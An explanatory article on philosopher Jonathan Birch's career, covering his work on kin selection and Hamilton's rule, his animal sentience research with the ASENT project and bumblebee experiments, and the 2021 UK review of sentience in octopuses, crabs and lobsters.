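# Jonathan Birch: from the philosophy of social evolution to research on animal and AI sentience

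## Who is Jonathan Birch, and what did he work on first?

Jonathan Birch is a British philosopher of biology and Professor of Philosophy at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). He is best known for his work on which animals can feel, and on how law and policy should treat those that might. He directs LSE's Jeremy Coller Centre for Animal Sentience, and since 2023 he has also written on whether AI systems could be sentient. But for most of his first decade in research, he studied the evolution of altruism and a long dispute among biologists about how to explain it mathematically.

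Birch uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Philosophers of mind often use the word more broadly, for conscious experience of any kind. Birch explained his narrower use to Beatrice Marchegiani, in *Interview with Jonathan Birch*, with a thought experiment about a being that experiences only light and dark and does not mind which. The being is conscious, but Birch thinks it has no interests, since nothing that happens to it matters to it. If darkness felt bad to it, it would have an interest that others ought to take into account. Sentience, as Birch defines it, is therefore a feature that he thinks is enough to make a being's interests count morally.

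According to his CV (Birch 2024), Birch studied Natural Sciences at Cambridge from 2005 to 2008. He told Marchegiani that he had probably never heard of philosophy as an academic subject until his second year, when he took an option in History and Philosophy of Science and heard Peter Lipton lecture on it with "real charisma and gravitas". He stayed in the field for an MPhil (2008–9) and a PhD on kin selection (2009–13), supervised by Tim Lewens. From 2012 to 2014 he held a junior research fellowship at Christ's College, Cambridge. He joined LSE as an assistant professor in 2014, and became associate professor in 2018 and full professor in 2023 (Birch 2024).

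Birch's early papers include one on innateness and one on the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. He came to social evolution by asking what an organism is, as he told the biologist David Sloan Wilson in a conversation in *Master Class*. An elephant is an organism and a herd of elephants is not, yet an elephant is itself a group of cells, and Birch wondered what kind of integration makes the difference. He came across a proposal by David Queller and Joan Strassmann that organisms are social groups with very high cooperation and very little conflict. To judge it, he needed a theory of how cooperation evolves.

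### Altruism and Hamilton's rule

In biology an altruistic act is one that lowers the actor's own lifetime reproduction and raises another's. Motive does not enter into it, so ants and bacteria can be altruists. The puzzle is that such behaviour exists at all. A helper pays a cost that its selfish neighbours do not pay, so one would expect natural selection to remove any gene for helping. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton published the answer on which most later work has built. Relatives tend to carry the same genes, so a gene that makes its carrier help a relative is often helping copies of itself. Biologists call this process kin selection. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which helping spreads:

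rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring, and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that its full sister can raise three more. Then rb is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so the gene spreads. If the sister gained only two, the gene would neither spread nor decline. If the recipient were a first cousin, with r = 1/8, rb would be only 0.375 for three extra offspring, and the gene would decline.

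The idea of kin selection is older than Hamilton's rule. Birch begins his doctoral dissertation, *Kin Selection*, with the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who supposedly said that he would jump into a river for two brothers or eight cousins. Birch also quotes a passage from 1955 in which Haldane made a similar calculation. Haldane imagined a rare gene that makes you rescue a drowning child at a one-in-ten risk of drowning yourself. If the child is your own, or your brother or sister, the rescues save five copies of the gene for every one lost. For a nephew the ratio is two and a half to one, for a first cousin the advantage is very slight, and for a first cousin once removed more copies are lost than saved. Haldane added that when he had pulled people out of the water himself, he had no time for such calculations. Birch takes up this point, explaining that relatives don't have to recognise one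 another if they live close together, which is how kin selection can operate among amoebae and bacteria.

Hamilton also proposed a new measure called inclusive fitness. It counts an individual's own reproduction, excluding the effects of help or harm from its neighbours, and adds the effects of the individual's behaviour on its neighbours' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. The animal that helped its sister lost one offspring of its own but was credited with 1.5 for its sister's extra offspring, so its inclusive fitness rose by 0.5.

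### The dispute over inclusive fitness

In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked this framework in *Nature*. The article polarised the field, partly because Wilson, as Woodford (2019) recounts in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, had once been a leading proponent of Hamilton's theory as an explanation of sterile worker insects. 137 people signed one of the replies. Nowak and his co-authors had written that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", which Andy Gardner and colleagues said was simply incorrect.

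Birch and Samir Okasha, another philosopher of science, argued in *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (2015) that the two camps were using the same three letters for different quantities. In what they call the special version of the rule, b and c are the fixed payoffs of a particular model, like the 3 and the 1 above. That version is exact only if payoffs add up. If two helpers together achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone, two numbers cannot describe the situation and the rule can fail. In the general version, which Queller formulated in 1992, b and c are statistical averages over a whole population.

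The derivation of the general version is short. Let p be 1 for an individual that carries the gene and 0 for one that does not, let p′ be the average value of p among its social partners, and let w be its number of offspring. The linear equation that best fits the population is

w = α − cp + bp′ + e

where α is a baseline and e is the error for each individual. George Price had shown that, if individuals pass on their genes without bias, average fitness times the change in the gene's frequency equals the covariance of w and p. Putting the first equation into the second gives

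w̄Δp̄ = (rb − c) var(p)

where r is the regression of partners' genes on one's own. So long as the population contains both carriers and non-carriers, the variance is positive, and the gene becomes more common exactly when rb > c, however complicated the payoffs. There is also an approximate version, the one that kin selection theorists use most, which assumes that selection is weak. Nowak's group had attacked the special version and Gardner's had defended the general one, and Birch and Okasha concluded that both groups were right.

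The critics also objected that if the rule is true whatever happens, it seems to explain nothing, and this objection is harder to answer. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, conceded much of it. He likened the general rule to the statement that a candidate becomes US president if and only if they win at least 270 electoral college votes. A state-by-state count neither predicts nor causes the national result, because it is the same result in finer detail. Similarly, anyone who knows enough to calculate r, b and c exactly can calculate the evolutionary change directly. Birch also argued that b and c are not always causes, using a hypothetical "hanger-on" trait that makes animals seek out fit companions. The statistics show a benefit from the companions' behaviour, even though the trait has no effect on anyone's fitness.

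He defended using the rule to organise causal explanations. A trait spreads because it benefits the actor, the actor's relatives, or both, or because of something other than selection on organisms, such as chance or migration. If biologists find that a spreading trait lowers its bearers' lifetime reproduction, the general rule implies that they should look for either something that brings genetically similar individuals together or a process other than selection. In the hanger-on example, rb equals c, so the rule correctly implies that if the trait spreads, selection is not the reason.

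This modest defence shifts the question from whether the rule is true to whether it divides up evolutionary change more usefully than its rivals do. Birch accepts this and names group selection theory as one rival. In a newer criticism on the same point, van Veelen points out in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* that one can add arbitrarily many terms to the regression, so there is no mathematical reason to stop at b and c. If so, the two-term rule has to be justified by the biological insight it gives.

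Inclusive fitness needed a separate defence because it is a property of an individual organism, whereas Hamilton's rule concerns a population. An organism can be credited with its effects on others only if each animal's reproduction can be written as a sum of parts, each due to a single actor. Birch agreed with the critics that real populations often break this assumption. For instance, an animal that gives an alarm call reveals its position to the predator, so it benefits less from other animals' calls.

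He avoided the problem by considering only tiny changes. If most animals call with probability q and mutants call with probability q + δ, a mutant's effects on itself and its neighbours are proportional to δ, while the troublesome interaction between two callers is proportional to δ², which is negligible when δ is small. Hamilton took from R. A. Fisher the view that evolution builds complex adaptations out of such small steps. In Fisher's analogy, someone who turns the knob of a microscope at random has nearly an even chance of improving the focus with a very small turn, and a much worse chance with a large one. Birch argued that inclusive fitness supplies a constant standard of improvement throughout this slow process, which an animal's own number of offspring does not.

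The argument depends on this gradualism, but Birch notes that later work by the geneticist H. Allen Orr suggests the early steps towards an adaptation are larger than Fisher supposed. Birch also did not make the stronger claim that organisms in general behave as if maximising their inclusive fitness, which he regards as a conjecture to test population by population. Even so, Levin and Grafen (2019), prominent defenders of inclusive fitness, expressly adopted his resolution in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*. The dispute continues. In November 2026, Wild and West (2026) responded in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* to a new proposal to drop inclusive fitness from the textbooks.

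### Kin selection and group selection

Much of the resistance to Hamilton came from biologists who preferred to explain altruism by group selection, the process in which groups with many altruists outproduce groups with few. The sibling example shows how close the two accounts are. In a version that follows David Sloan Wilson, half the offspring in one large family carry a new gene for helping that the rest of the population lacks. Each carrier gives up 1 offspring to help its siblings have 3 more in total, so each member of the family gains 1.5 on average from the help. The carriers end up 0.5 ahead of the wider population, while their selfish siblings, who give up nothing, end up 1.5 ahead. The selfish siblings have more offspring than the carriers, but the gene still spreads because nearly all the selfish individuals in the population live in families with no helpers.

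David Sloan Wilson concludes that altruism evolves through differences between groups, and that Hamilton's rule obscures this. Birch replied that a supporter of kin selection could just as fairly complain that describing altruism's evolution in terms of groups obscures relatedness. Both descriptions are correct, and Birch and Okasha show that they come from splitting the same covariance in different ways.

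That proof of equivalence is about genes, but field biologists usually measure behaviour. They hope to split evolutionary change into the strength of selection on a behaviour and the degree to which offspring inherit it. Queller had worked out when this is possible, and he called the requirement the separation condition. A biologist predicts each animal's reproductive success from its own behaviour and its partner's. The condition is met when the errors in these predictions are not correlated with the animals' genes. If carriers of the helping gene regularly do better than predicted, the model has missed part of the evolutionary change and its forecasts will be misleading.

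In 2012, Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues thought they had refuted Queller with a game in which two players receive an extra payoff only when both cooperate. Birch and James Marshall, a computer scientist at Sheffield, reanalysed the game in *Queller's 'Separation Condition' Explained and Defended* (2014). They noticed that van Veelen's group had predicted success from an animal's own behaviour alone, whereas Queller's claim concerned models that also include the partner's behaviour. When the model includes both, the separation fails if relatives interact, joint cooperation carries an extra payoff, and the gene produces the behaviour only some of the time. The usual group selection model fails in the same circumstances, so neither approach is more general in this respect.

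In his first book, *The Philosophy of Social Evolution* (Oxford University Press, October 2017), Birch tried to explain what distinguishes kin selection from group selection if the equations do not. He describes populations by two quantities: K, the genetic similarity between social partners that comes from real kinship, and G, the degree to which the population falls into stable groups with clear boundaries. The process is kin selection where K is high and G is low, and group selection where G is high and K is low. A well-mixed population has little of either. The cells of a clonal colony have high levels of both, and Birch sees no point in arguing about which name to use in that case. Most real populations lie in between, so there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of selection.

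David Sloan Wilson objected that two dimensions are too few. Plants whose seeds fall nearby grow among relatives but also compete with them, which can cancel the advantage of helping. Birch agreed that the scale of competition also matters, and claimed only that K and G are among the important variables.

### Microbes, cells and culture

The later chapters of the book extend Hamilton's ideas, and the fullest account of them is a review by two philosophers, Brusse and Sterelny, in *The Philosophy of Social Evolution*. Bacteria can pass genes to their neighbours during life, so an interaction between two of them may make them more related. Birch rewrites Hamilton's rule to allow for relatedness that changes over time. In his version, genes for helping could spread even if the bacteria start out no more alike than expected by chance, which may help explain why microbes cooperate so much.

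Another chapter returns to the idea of the organism as a society of cells. Larger groups of cells can support more specialists, and specialists work more efficiently, which allows the group to grow larger still. This feedback loop runs only under very particular conditions. Brusse and Sterelny count that in the account's favour, since complex multicellular life has evolved so rarely, and they call the chapter "the sleeper of the book".

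Birch builds a parallel theory for human culture. Two people who learned to tie their shoelaces from the same teacher are cultural siblings for that skill. If people deal mainly with their cultural kin, a custom of making sacrifices for others can spread by learning, the way a gene for helping spreads by inheritance. Birch offers this as a possible explanation for why people from many societies give up money to benefit others in experiments.

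Brusse and Sterelny thought the book superb and praised it for not overstating what Hamilton's rule can do. Most of their doubts concern culture. Birch treats beliefs and preferences as what people transmit, but the reviewers would rather count tools and actions, because learners copy what they can see and it is hard to say when two people hold the same belief. His derivation also assumes that everyone has the same number of cultural parents, although other theory suggests that the number of available teachers matters a great deal. They also think it less likely than he does that generosity leaves the generous worse off in the long run.

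They also found a problem with the main framework. Because K measures kinship by descent, bacteria that become similar by swapping genes have no clear place in the space of K and G, though Birch gives them a whole chapter. The problem seems to arise because Birch changed his mind about what "kin selection" means. In his dissertation he had used the term in the broadest possible sense, for any process in which resemblance between partners matters, and saw nothing wrong with doing so. By 2017 he had narrowed it to genealogical relatives, which distinguished it clearly from group selection but made it less general than he had earlier wanted.

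The evolutionary biologist J. Arvid Ågren (2018), in *The Hamiltonian view of social evolution*, called Birch's book a "passionate defence" of Hamilton's approach and singled out the extension to mobile genes as one of its most exciting implications. Rubin (2019) also reviewed the book in *Economics & Philosophy*, under the title *The Philosophy of Social Evolution*.

In 2014, before the book came out, Birch was one of four UK philosophers to receive a Philip Leverhulme Prize, according to his homepage. The Leverhulme Trust gives the prize to researchers whose work has already attracted international attention and whose future looks exceptionally promising. His award was worth £100,000 over three years, from 2015 to 2018.

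## How did he come to study animal sentience, and what did his ERC project find?

Birch came to study animal sentience through social insects. He told Falling Walls, a science foundation in Berlin, that bees, ants, wasps and termites seem to cooperate far more harmoniously than humans do, with brains a fraction of the size. He began to wonder whether an individual insect's brain, if it can produce such rich behaviour, might also support some form of sentience. He also had an ethical motive. He worries that people treat animals very unlike themselves as resources to use without limit, and he thinks limits apply as soon as there is a serious chance that an animal can suffer.

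Birch told Marchegiani that his interest in animal welfare went back at least as far as his interest in philosophy, though he did not know when he first thought about it in terms of sentience. He named *Sentience and Animal Welfare* (2014), by the animal welfare scientist Donald Broom, as a key influence.

### A precautionary principle for animals

Birch was still publishing on altruism when he turned to policy. *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (2017) came out in the same year as his first book and drew 20 commentaries. It is about how sure lawmakers must be that an animal is sentient before they protect it. Birch thought the common answer, to give the animal the benefit of the doubt, still left confusion about how much evidence this requires and what a government should then do. The EU's Lisbon Treaty, for instance, calls all animals sentient beings, but European laws protect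 only some of them, which lawmakers choose case by case.

His principle has a rule about evidence and a rule about action. An order of animals passes the evidence rule if an experiment of normal scientific quality finds a statistically significant sign of sentience in at least one of its species. An order is a broad group such as the decapods, which include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. Birch chose a broad unit because a law covering only the tested species would leave out their close relatives. Once an order passes, the action rule requires animal welfare law to cover all of it. Lawmakers then have to find cost-effective ways to protect these animals wherever people use them, from kitchens to laboratories.

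To show signs of sentience, an animal has to combine information about an injury with information about its other needs and respond flexibly. Reflexes do not count, and neither does merely having nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect damage. Hermit crabs do this when they put up with a stronger electric shock before leaving a shell they like than before leaving a poor one, a motivational trade-off between a harmful stimulus and a reward. Based on this and other evidence from crabs, Birch thought there was a good case that decapods met this standard. At the time, welfare law in the UK, the EU and the US did not cover them.

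Several commentators thought one sign was too few. Mallatt (2017), in *Shoring up the precautionary BAR*, asked for a second, and Woodruff (2017), in *Scientific uncertainty and the animal sentience precautionary principle*, wanted substantially more. Their worry had a precedent. In 2005 a European food safety panel recommended protecting decapods, partly because earlier experiments seemed to show that opiates dulled pain in crabs. A later experiment failed to repeat the finding, and the researchers suggested that the drug might only have stopped the crabs from moving for a while.

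Birch (2017), in *Refining the precautionary framework*, replied that one demanding sign is better evidence than two weak ones, and that waiting is risky because decades may pass before lawmakers reconsider an order of animals they left out. But he conceded that where there is only one sign, or scientists dispute it, a government may fund urgent research and review the matter soon instead of legislating at once. If the research finds nothing significant either way, the government should lean towards protection. This concession weakens the original rule a good deal, though it still rules out doing nothing.

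Other commentators had the opposite objection. Browning, who later joined Birch's research team, thought the standard might be too high and wanted to admit anecdotes from several reliable observers. Birch agreed that anecdotes can help scientists understand behaviour. But in a dispute over legislation, each side will suspect the other's witnesses, so he wanted a standard that both could accept. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the psychologist Zoltan Dienes found the combination of a low bar and a rule for action "both sensible and compelling".

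The biologist Shelley Adamo raised a different problem. An artificial neural network had learned to steer a small robotic rat through a water maze, a task that scientists set real rats, so this kind of learning may not be a sign of sentience. Birch replied that he could not entirely rule out sentience in such networks, and left that debate for another occasion.

### The ASENT project

In 2019 the European Research Council (ERC) awarded Birch a Starting Grant, which supports promising early-career researchers. The grant was worth €1.5 million, according to LSE, and paid for a five-year project called Foundations of Animal Sentience (ASENT), which began in 2020. Birch proposed to work out what sentience does for an animal, which abilities justify calling an animal sentient, and how sentience varies between species. He also planned to develop experimental tests, using bees as a case study, and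 to study how sentience bears on welfare and ethics.

LSE's *Foundations of Animal Sentience (ASENT)* lists among the project's postdoctoral researchers the biologist Andrew Crump and the philosophers Matthias Michel, Simon Brown and Heather Browning, who had worked as a zookeeper. Lars Chittka's laboratory at Queen Mary University of London ran bee experiments with the project team. *Foundations of Animal Sentience*, a page on CORDIS, the European Commission's service for publicising research results, lists about fifty publications from the project, on subjects ranging from dairy cows' access to pasture to laboratory-grown human brain tissue.

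### Five dimensions of consciousness

Is an octopus more conscious than a bee? Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, argued that no single scale could answer such a question. Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton, both at Cambridge, study cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and corvids (the crow family). With Birch they proposed five ways in which conscious experience can vary:

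- **Perceptual richness** is the detail in which an animal consciously perceives the world. It differs from one sense to another: elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans, but less detailed vision.
- **Evaluative richness** is the detail in which experiences feel good or bad. Some animals may register small changes in their situation, others only large ones. Rats will enter a colder chamber for a sweeter drink, which suggests that they weigh one against the other.
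- **Unity** is the degree to which everything an animal experiences at one moment belongs to a single subject.
- **Temporality** is the joining of experiences over time, from seeing continuous movement to recalling the past and planning ahead. Scrub-jays plan for the future when they store food.
- **Selfhood** ranges from telling one's own body apart from the world to being aware of oneself as the subject of experiences. Recognising oneself in a mirror lies somewhere between the two. In a disputed study from 2019, even a small fish, the cleaner wrasse, appeared to do it.

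On unity, Birch and his co-authors raise the possibility, without endorsing it, that one animal could be several conscious subjects. A bird could conceivably be two. Birds lack the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of a mammal's brain. When a pigeon is trained on a task with one eye and tested with the other, what it learned carries over if it saw the stimulus in the lower front part of its view, which guides pecking, but in nearly all pigeons it does not carry over from the rest. An octopus, whose arms are partly independent of its brain, could be as many as nine subjects.

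They wanted scientists to profile each species across the five dimensions, and they sketched profiles of elephants, corvids and cephalopods, offered as conjectures. They had no numerical scales, and it may not be possible to rank species even on a single dimension. One species might take in more of a scene at once while another sees finer differences, so neither would have richer vision overall.

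CORDIS's project summary describes the framework as already influential, and other researchers' work supports that. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, called it "heuristically valuable", and *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) adapts it to study how people judge whether animals are conscious. Leonard Dung and Albert Newen also built on it but preferred ten dimensions, according to *All animals are conscious in their own way*. There has been less progress on measurement. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) applies all five dimensions to the crow family, but only qualitatively, because the framework would need to be developed further to give precise scores.

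### Looking for consciousness without a theory of it

A profile shows what an animal's experience might be like if it has any. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) explained why applying the best theory of human consciousness to bees, which he called the theory-heavy approach, can't settle whether a bee has any. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to its systems for memory, planning, speech and so on. The evidence for this comes from human adults who can report what they experience, so it doesn't show how much of the human network an animal could lack and still be conscious. No other animal has the whole network, while a very simple robot could have some sort of broadcast system.

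Theories with fewer requirements for consciousness are easier to apply to animals, but the evidence for them is weaker. Björn Merker's theory places the basis of consciousness in the midbrain, and insects have a structure that does a similar job. Merker relied heavily on children born with severe damage to the cortex, whose carers described them recognising people and reacting with emotion. But these children cannot report any experiences, and they often have some cortex left.

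The alternative is to argue from behaviour without a theory of consciousness. The philosopher Michael Tye proposed that if an animal reacts to harm as we do, we may infer that it feels pain as we do, unless we have reason to think the cause is different. Birch replied that we need a theory to know what would count as such a reason. Rats' spinal cords can learn to avoid harm even when disconnected from the brain, and he thought it credulous to infer consciousness from that alone.

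His own strategy, which he called theory-light, starts from one assumption, the facilitation hypothesis: perceiving something consciously makes a cluster of mental abilities easier than perceiving the same thing unconsciously does. Scientists first have to find out which abilities these are in humans. Birch suggested three candidates:

- **Trace conditioning** is learning to link two events with a gap between them, such as a tone and a puff of air to the eye a second later. People learn to blink at the right moment only if they are aware of both events and the interval.
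- **Rapid reversal learning** is adjusting quickly when a signal changes its meaning. In one experiment, people who consciously saw arrows adapted within 100 trials when the arrows began to point away from a target instead of towards it. People who perceived them only unconsciously did not.
- **Cross-modal learning** is linking information from different senses, such as a smell and a shape. The evidence that consciousness helps with this is less settled.

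The next step is to look for the same abilities in an animal. A sceptic could still say that the animal does all this unconsciously, so Birch added a further test. It uses masking, in which experimenters stop people from consciously seeing an image by showing another immediately after it. An animal cannot say whether the mask has worked. But if the same mask disables all the abilities in the cluster and leaves simpler learning intact, as in humans, that would be evidence both that the mask works and that the abilities involve consciousness.

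By 2020, researchers had some of the evidence needed to assess whether bees were conscious. Honeybees could link a smell to sugar that arrived about five seconds later, though nobody had shown that they learned the length of the delay. In a different task, bumblebees could time intervals of 6, 12 and 36 seconds. Bees quickly relearned which colour signalled nectar, and bumblebees trained on a circular pattern of scent later preferred a circular visual pattern. But nobody had tested how masking affected these abilities, and Birch took no side on whether bees were conscious.

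Birch's approach still rests on an assumption, though a modest one. According to *Insect Consciousness* (2021), proposals of this kind may be the best way forward, but they make sense only if very different brains can produce consciousness. Anyone who identifies consciousness with particular structures in the human brain will not accept the evidence. *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025) raises a related objection to relying on behavioural markers. Even if they show that insects are probably conscious, they do not explain how or why. Birch hopes that evidence from many species will eventually help scientists build a better theory.

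Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, two Israeli scientists who worked with ASENT, favour a single, more elaborate marker called unlimited associative learning, an open-ended capacity to learn by association. Birch wrote two papers about it with them, in 2020 and 2021. *Consciousness at sea* (2025) raises the worry that, without a theory, there is little reason to trust such a marker.

CORDIS calls the theory-light strategy "widely adopted". Many researchers do now look for clusters of markers without committing to a theory, but some of them proposed similar methods before Birch did, and he drew on their work.

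### The bumblebee experiments

The abilities in Birch's cluster concern conscious perception, which is not enough for sentience in his sense. Evidence of pain requires different experiments. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (2017) suggested testing whether bees trade off harm against other needs and whether they groom an injured spot. Chittka's laboratory later ran both tests on bumblebees. Birch's colleague Crump was an author of both studies, but Birch was not an author of either.

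Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, let 41 bees, one at a time, choose among four feeders. Two always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two were a different colour and held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. After the bees had fed freely, they heated the first pair to 55 °C. When all four feeders were equally sweet, the heated pair's share of feeding fell from 50% to 30%. The bees used the heated feeders more when the unheated ones held weaker solutions.

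Bees prefer sweeter food anyway, so the important result is that the sweetness of the cool feeders affected their choices more when the other feeders were hot. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.039). In 2017 Birch had discussed a proposal to lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and accepted that researchers would then have to repeat experiments like the hermit crab ones with larger samples. Under that threshold, they would also have to repeat the bee experiment.

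The bees seem to have decided from memory. A bee cannot tell how sweet a solution is until she tastes it, yet the average number of landings without feeding fell from 2.45 on the first foraging trip to 1.09 on the last. The bees had evidently learned which colours or places to avoid. A reflex in the body could not learn this, so the trade-off must involve the brain.

*Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues, 2024) reports the second experiment. The researchers touched 30 bees on one antenna with a soldering iron at 65 °C, touched 28 with the iron unheated and left 24 untouched. In the first two minutes, the bees touched with the hot iron groomed that antenna for 6.65 seconds on average and the other for 0.75 seconds. Those touched with the unheated iron groomed the touched antenna for 1.19 seconds and the other for 0.55, a difference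 that could easily be chance. Over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed a touched antenna more whether or not the iron had been hot, so the effect of heat was brief. The researchers compare it with the short first burst of grooming in mice after a painful injection.

The result undermines a common argument that insects don't feel pain because they ignore their injuries. It also brought bees and their relatives to five of the eight signs of pain in a framework Birch's team developed, enough for a rating of "strong evidence". The rating depends on how many signs an animal shows, so it is only as reliable as those signs are.

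### What a trade-off can show

Brown and Birch (2025) examined one of those signs in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* Simon Brown had criticised the team's work in an earlier commentary, arguing that pain may make trade-offs harder because it captures attention. Someone who has just stubbed a toe, for example, is not well placed to weigh up options. Brown and Birch accept that pain often interferes with careful thought, but suggest that it may also drive a faster and older way of deciding, in which the stronger feeling determines the choice.

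A more basic gap is that nobody knows whether people need consciousness to make trade-offs. Experimenters can show people an image so that they perceive it only unconsciously, but have no reliable way to do the same with a pain or a pleasure. Researchers also don't yet know whether species that make trade-offs tend to have other abilities, such as trace conditioning.

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, will cross a harmful barrier of copper or sugar to reach a smell that usually means food. It does so more readily when the smell is strong, the barrier is weak or the worm is hungry. In some cases the decision needs only three neurons: two that sense the competing chemicals and one that adds up their signals. Brown and Birch do not rule out that the worm is sentient, but this mechanism does not require the worm to represent the food, the barrier or itself.

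They conclude that the mechanism behind a trade-off matters more than the trade-off itself. Bees learn to associate neutral colours and places with rewards and harms, and hermit crabs combine a shell's size, weight, fit and colour with the threat from predators. These cases are better evidence than the worm's, but they are far from conclusive, and other laboratories have not repeated some of the experiments. Comparing the choices a bee makes from memory with those it makes while exposed to the heat could reveal more. If present pain captures attention in a way that remembered pain does not, the bee might demand more sugar while on the hot feeder.

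The neurobiologist Björn Brembs doubts that this kind of refinement will save the criterion. He points out that a single inhibitory connection between neurons produces what looks like the worm weighing hunger against the risk of drying out. In courting fruit flies, rising dopamine gradually silences the neurons that detect threats, so a male that keeps courting in danger has not weighed anything up. As scientists trace more circuits, they may explain away every sign defined by behaviour. Brown and Birch would agree about simple circuits like the worm's. But a known mechanism need not count against sentience, since any sentient animal's decisions must also have a mechanism.

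Birch told CORDIS, in *A framework for animal sentience*, that the bee work is "not proof of pain", though he thinks it should change how people treat insects. He doesn't expect any experiment to put the matter beyond reasonable doubt. He called the project "more successful than I dared to imagine", particularly for its effects outside science, above all the 2021 review that led the UK government to recognise octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient.

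## What part did he play in British animal law, and what is the Jeremy Coller Centre?

The 2021 review came about because of Brexit. When the UK left the EU, it left the treaty that calls animals sentient beings, and the government promised to recognise animal sentience in its own law. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill reached Parliament in May 2021. A government press release, quoted by the website BrightVibes, announced that vertebrates would now be recognised as sentient. The bill left out all invertebrates, despite much earlier debate about whether welfare law should include cephalopod molluscs, such as octopuses, and decapod crustaceans, such as crabs.

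Defra, the environment ministry, had already sought advice on these two groups in 2020, as a member of the review team recalls in LSE's *Invertebrate sentience welfare and policy* (2023). Birch won the six-month, £33,150 contract with the help of LSE's in-house consultancy. Three of his co-authors, Alexandra Schnell, Heather Browning and Andrew Crump, were already working with him on animal minds. The fourth, Charlotte Burn, studies animal welfare at the Royal Veterinary College.

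### How the review graded the evidence

Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) drew on more than 300 scientific studies in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*. They started from seven criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had drawn up in 1991 with vertebrates in mind. Some seemed too narrow, such as the requirement for opioid receptors, since an invertebrate might regulate pain with other chemicals. Others were too easy to meet. One required only a response to harm "functionally similar" to a human's, but a person who touches a hot stove starts to pull the hand away before feeling any pain, so a similar reflex in an animal would be little evidence that it feels pain.

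Their own list has eight criteria:

1. The animal has nociceptors, which detect damage.
2. Its brain has regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the animal's own brain chemicals change its response to harm in the way one would expect if they relieved pain.
5. It makes motivational trade-offs between a threat and a reward.
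6. It protects or tends the injured part of its body, in a way that goes beyond a reflex.
7. It learns to associate harm with something neutral, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
8. When injured, it values a painkiller or anaesthetic, for example by choosing the place where it can get one.

The team rated how confident they were that each group of animals met each criterion. "Very high" confidence meant the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt. "High" meant the team were convinced, although some room for doubt remained. "Medium" meant they had concerns about how reliable the evidence was. "Low" meant there was little evidence either way, so a low rating does not suggest that the animals fail the criterion.

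The overall grade depends on how many criteria a group meets with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight amount to very strong evidence of sentience, five or six to strong evidence, three or four to substantial evidence, and two to some evidence. With one or none, sentience is unknown, or unlikely if good studies have shown that the other features are absent. By this standard laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, and jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any. Applied to the review's confidence ratings, the scheme gives these results:

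| Animals | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | Strong |
| Cuttlefish | 1, 2, 3, 7 | Substantial |
| Squid | 1, 2, 3, 7 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 1, 2, 6 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 1, 2, 4 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 1, 2 | Some |
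| Caridean shrimps | 1, 2 | Some |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Unknown |
| Penaeid shrimps, the farmed kind | 1 | Unknown |

The review's closing chapter describes the evidence for caridean shrimps as substantial, but by the review's own ratings they meet only two of the three criteria needed for that grade. No group got more than medium confidence for motivational trade-offs, even though this behaviour in hermit crabs had figured prominently in Birch's 2017 case for protecting decapods.

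Octopuses ranked highest partly because of a single experiment, published by Robyn Crook in 2021. She injected dilute acetic acid into one arm of each of eight octopuses and confined them in the chamber they had liked best. They then avoided that chamber and came to prefer another in which she had given them lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Seven octopuses injected with salt water showed no such change. Recordings showed prolonged activity in the nerves between arm and brain after the acid injection, and lidocaine stopped it. The team had high confidence from this evidence alone that octopuses met criterion 8, which they considered particularly compelling. They found no evidence that any decapod met it.

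The team recommended that welfare law cover every cephalopod and decapod, despite the uneven grades. Scientists had studied octopuses and true crabs far more than the rest, often because they were easy to keep or lived near a laboratory, so a law that followed the grades would have made protection depend on how much each kind of animal had been studied. Lawmakers had never required evidence for each vertebrate species. Much of the evidence about mammals comes from laboratory rats, but the law also protects mammals that nobody has tested.

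This reasoning is weakest for the penaeid shrimps. The team had only low confidence that their brains combine information from different senses, whereas all mammals share a neocortex, the part of the brain most closely linked to experience in humans. Comstock (2022), in *Pain in Pleocyemata, but not in Dendrobranchiata?*, thought the case for pain was weaker in this branch of the decapods than in the other, which includes crabs and lobsters. Some studies report that chemicals reduce the shrimps' reactions to harm, but the chemicals may simply have made them less alert. Part of the team's answer was that a law protecting only some shrimps would confuse people.

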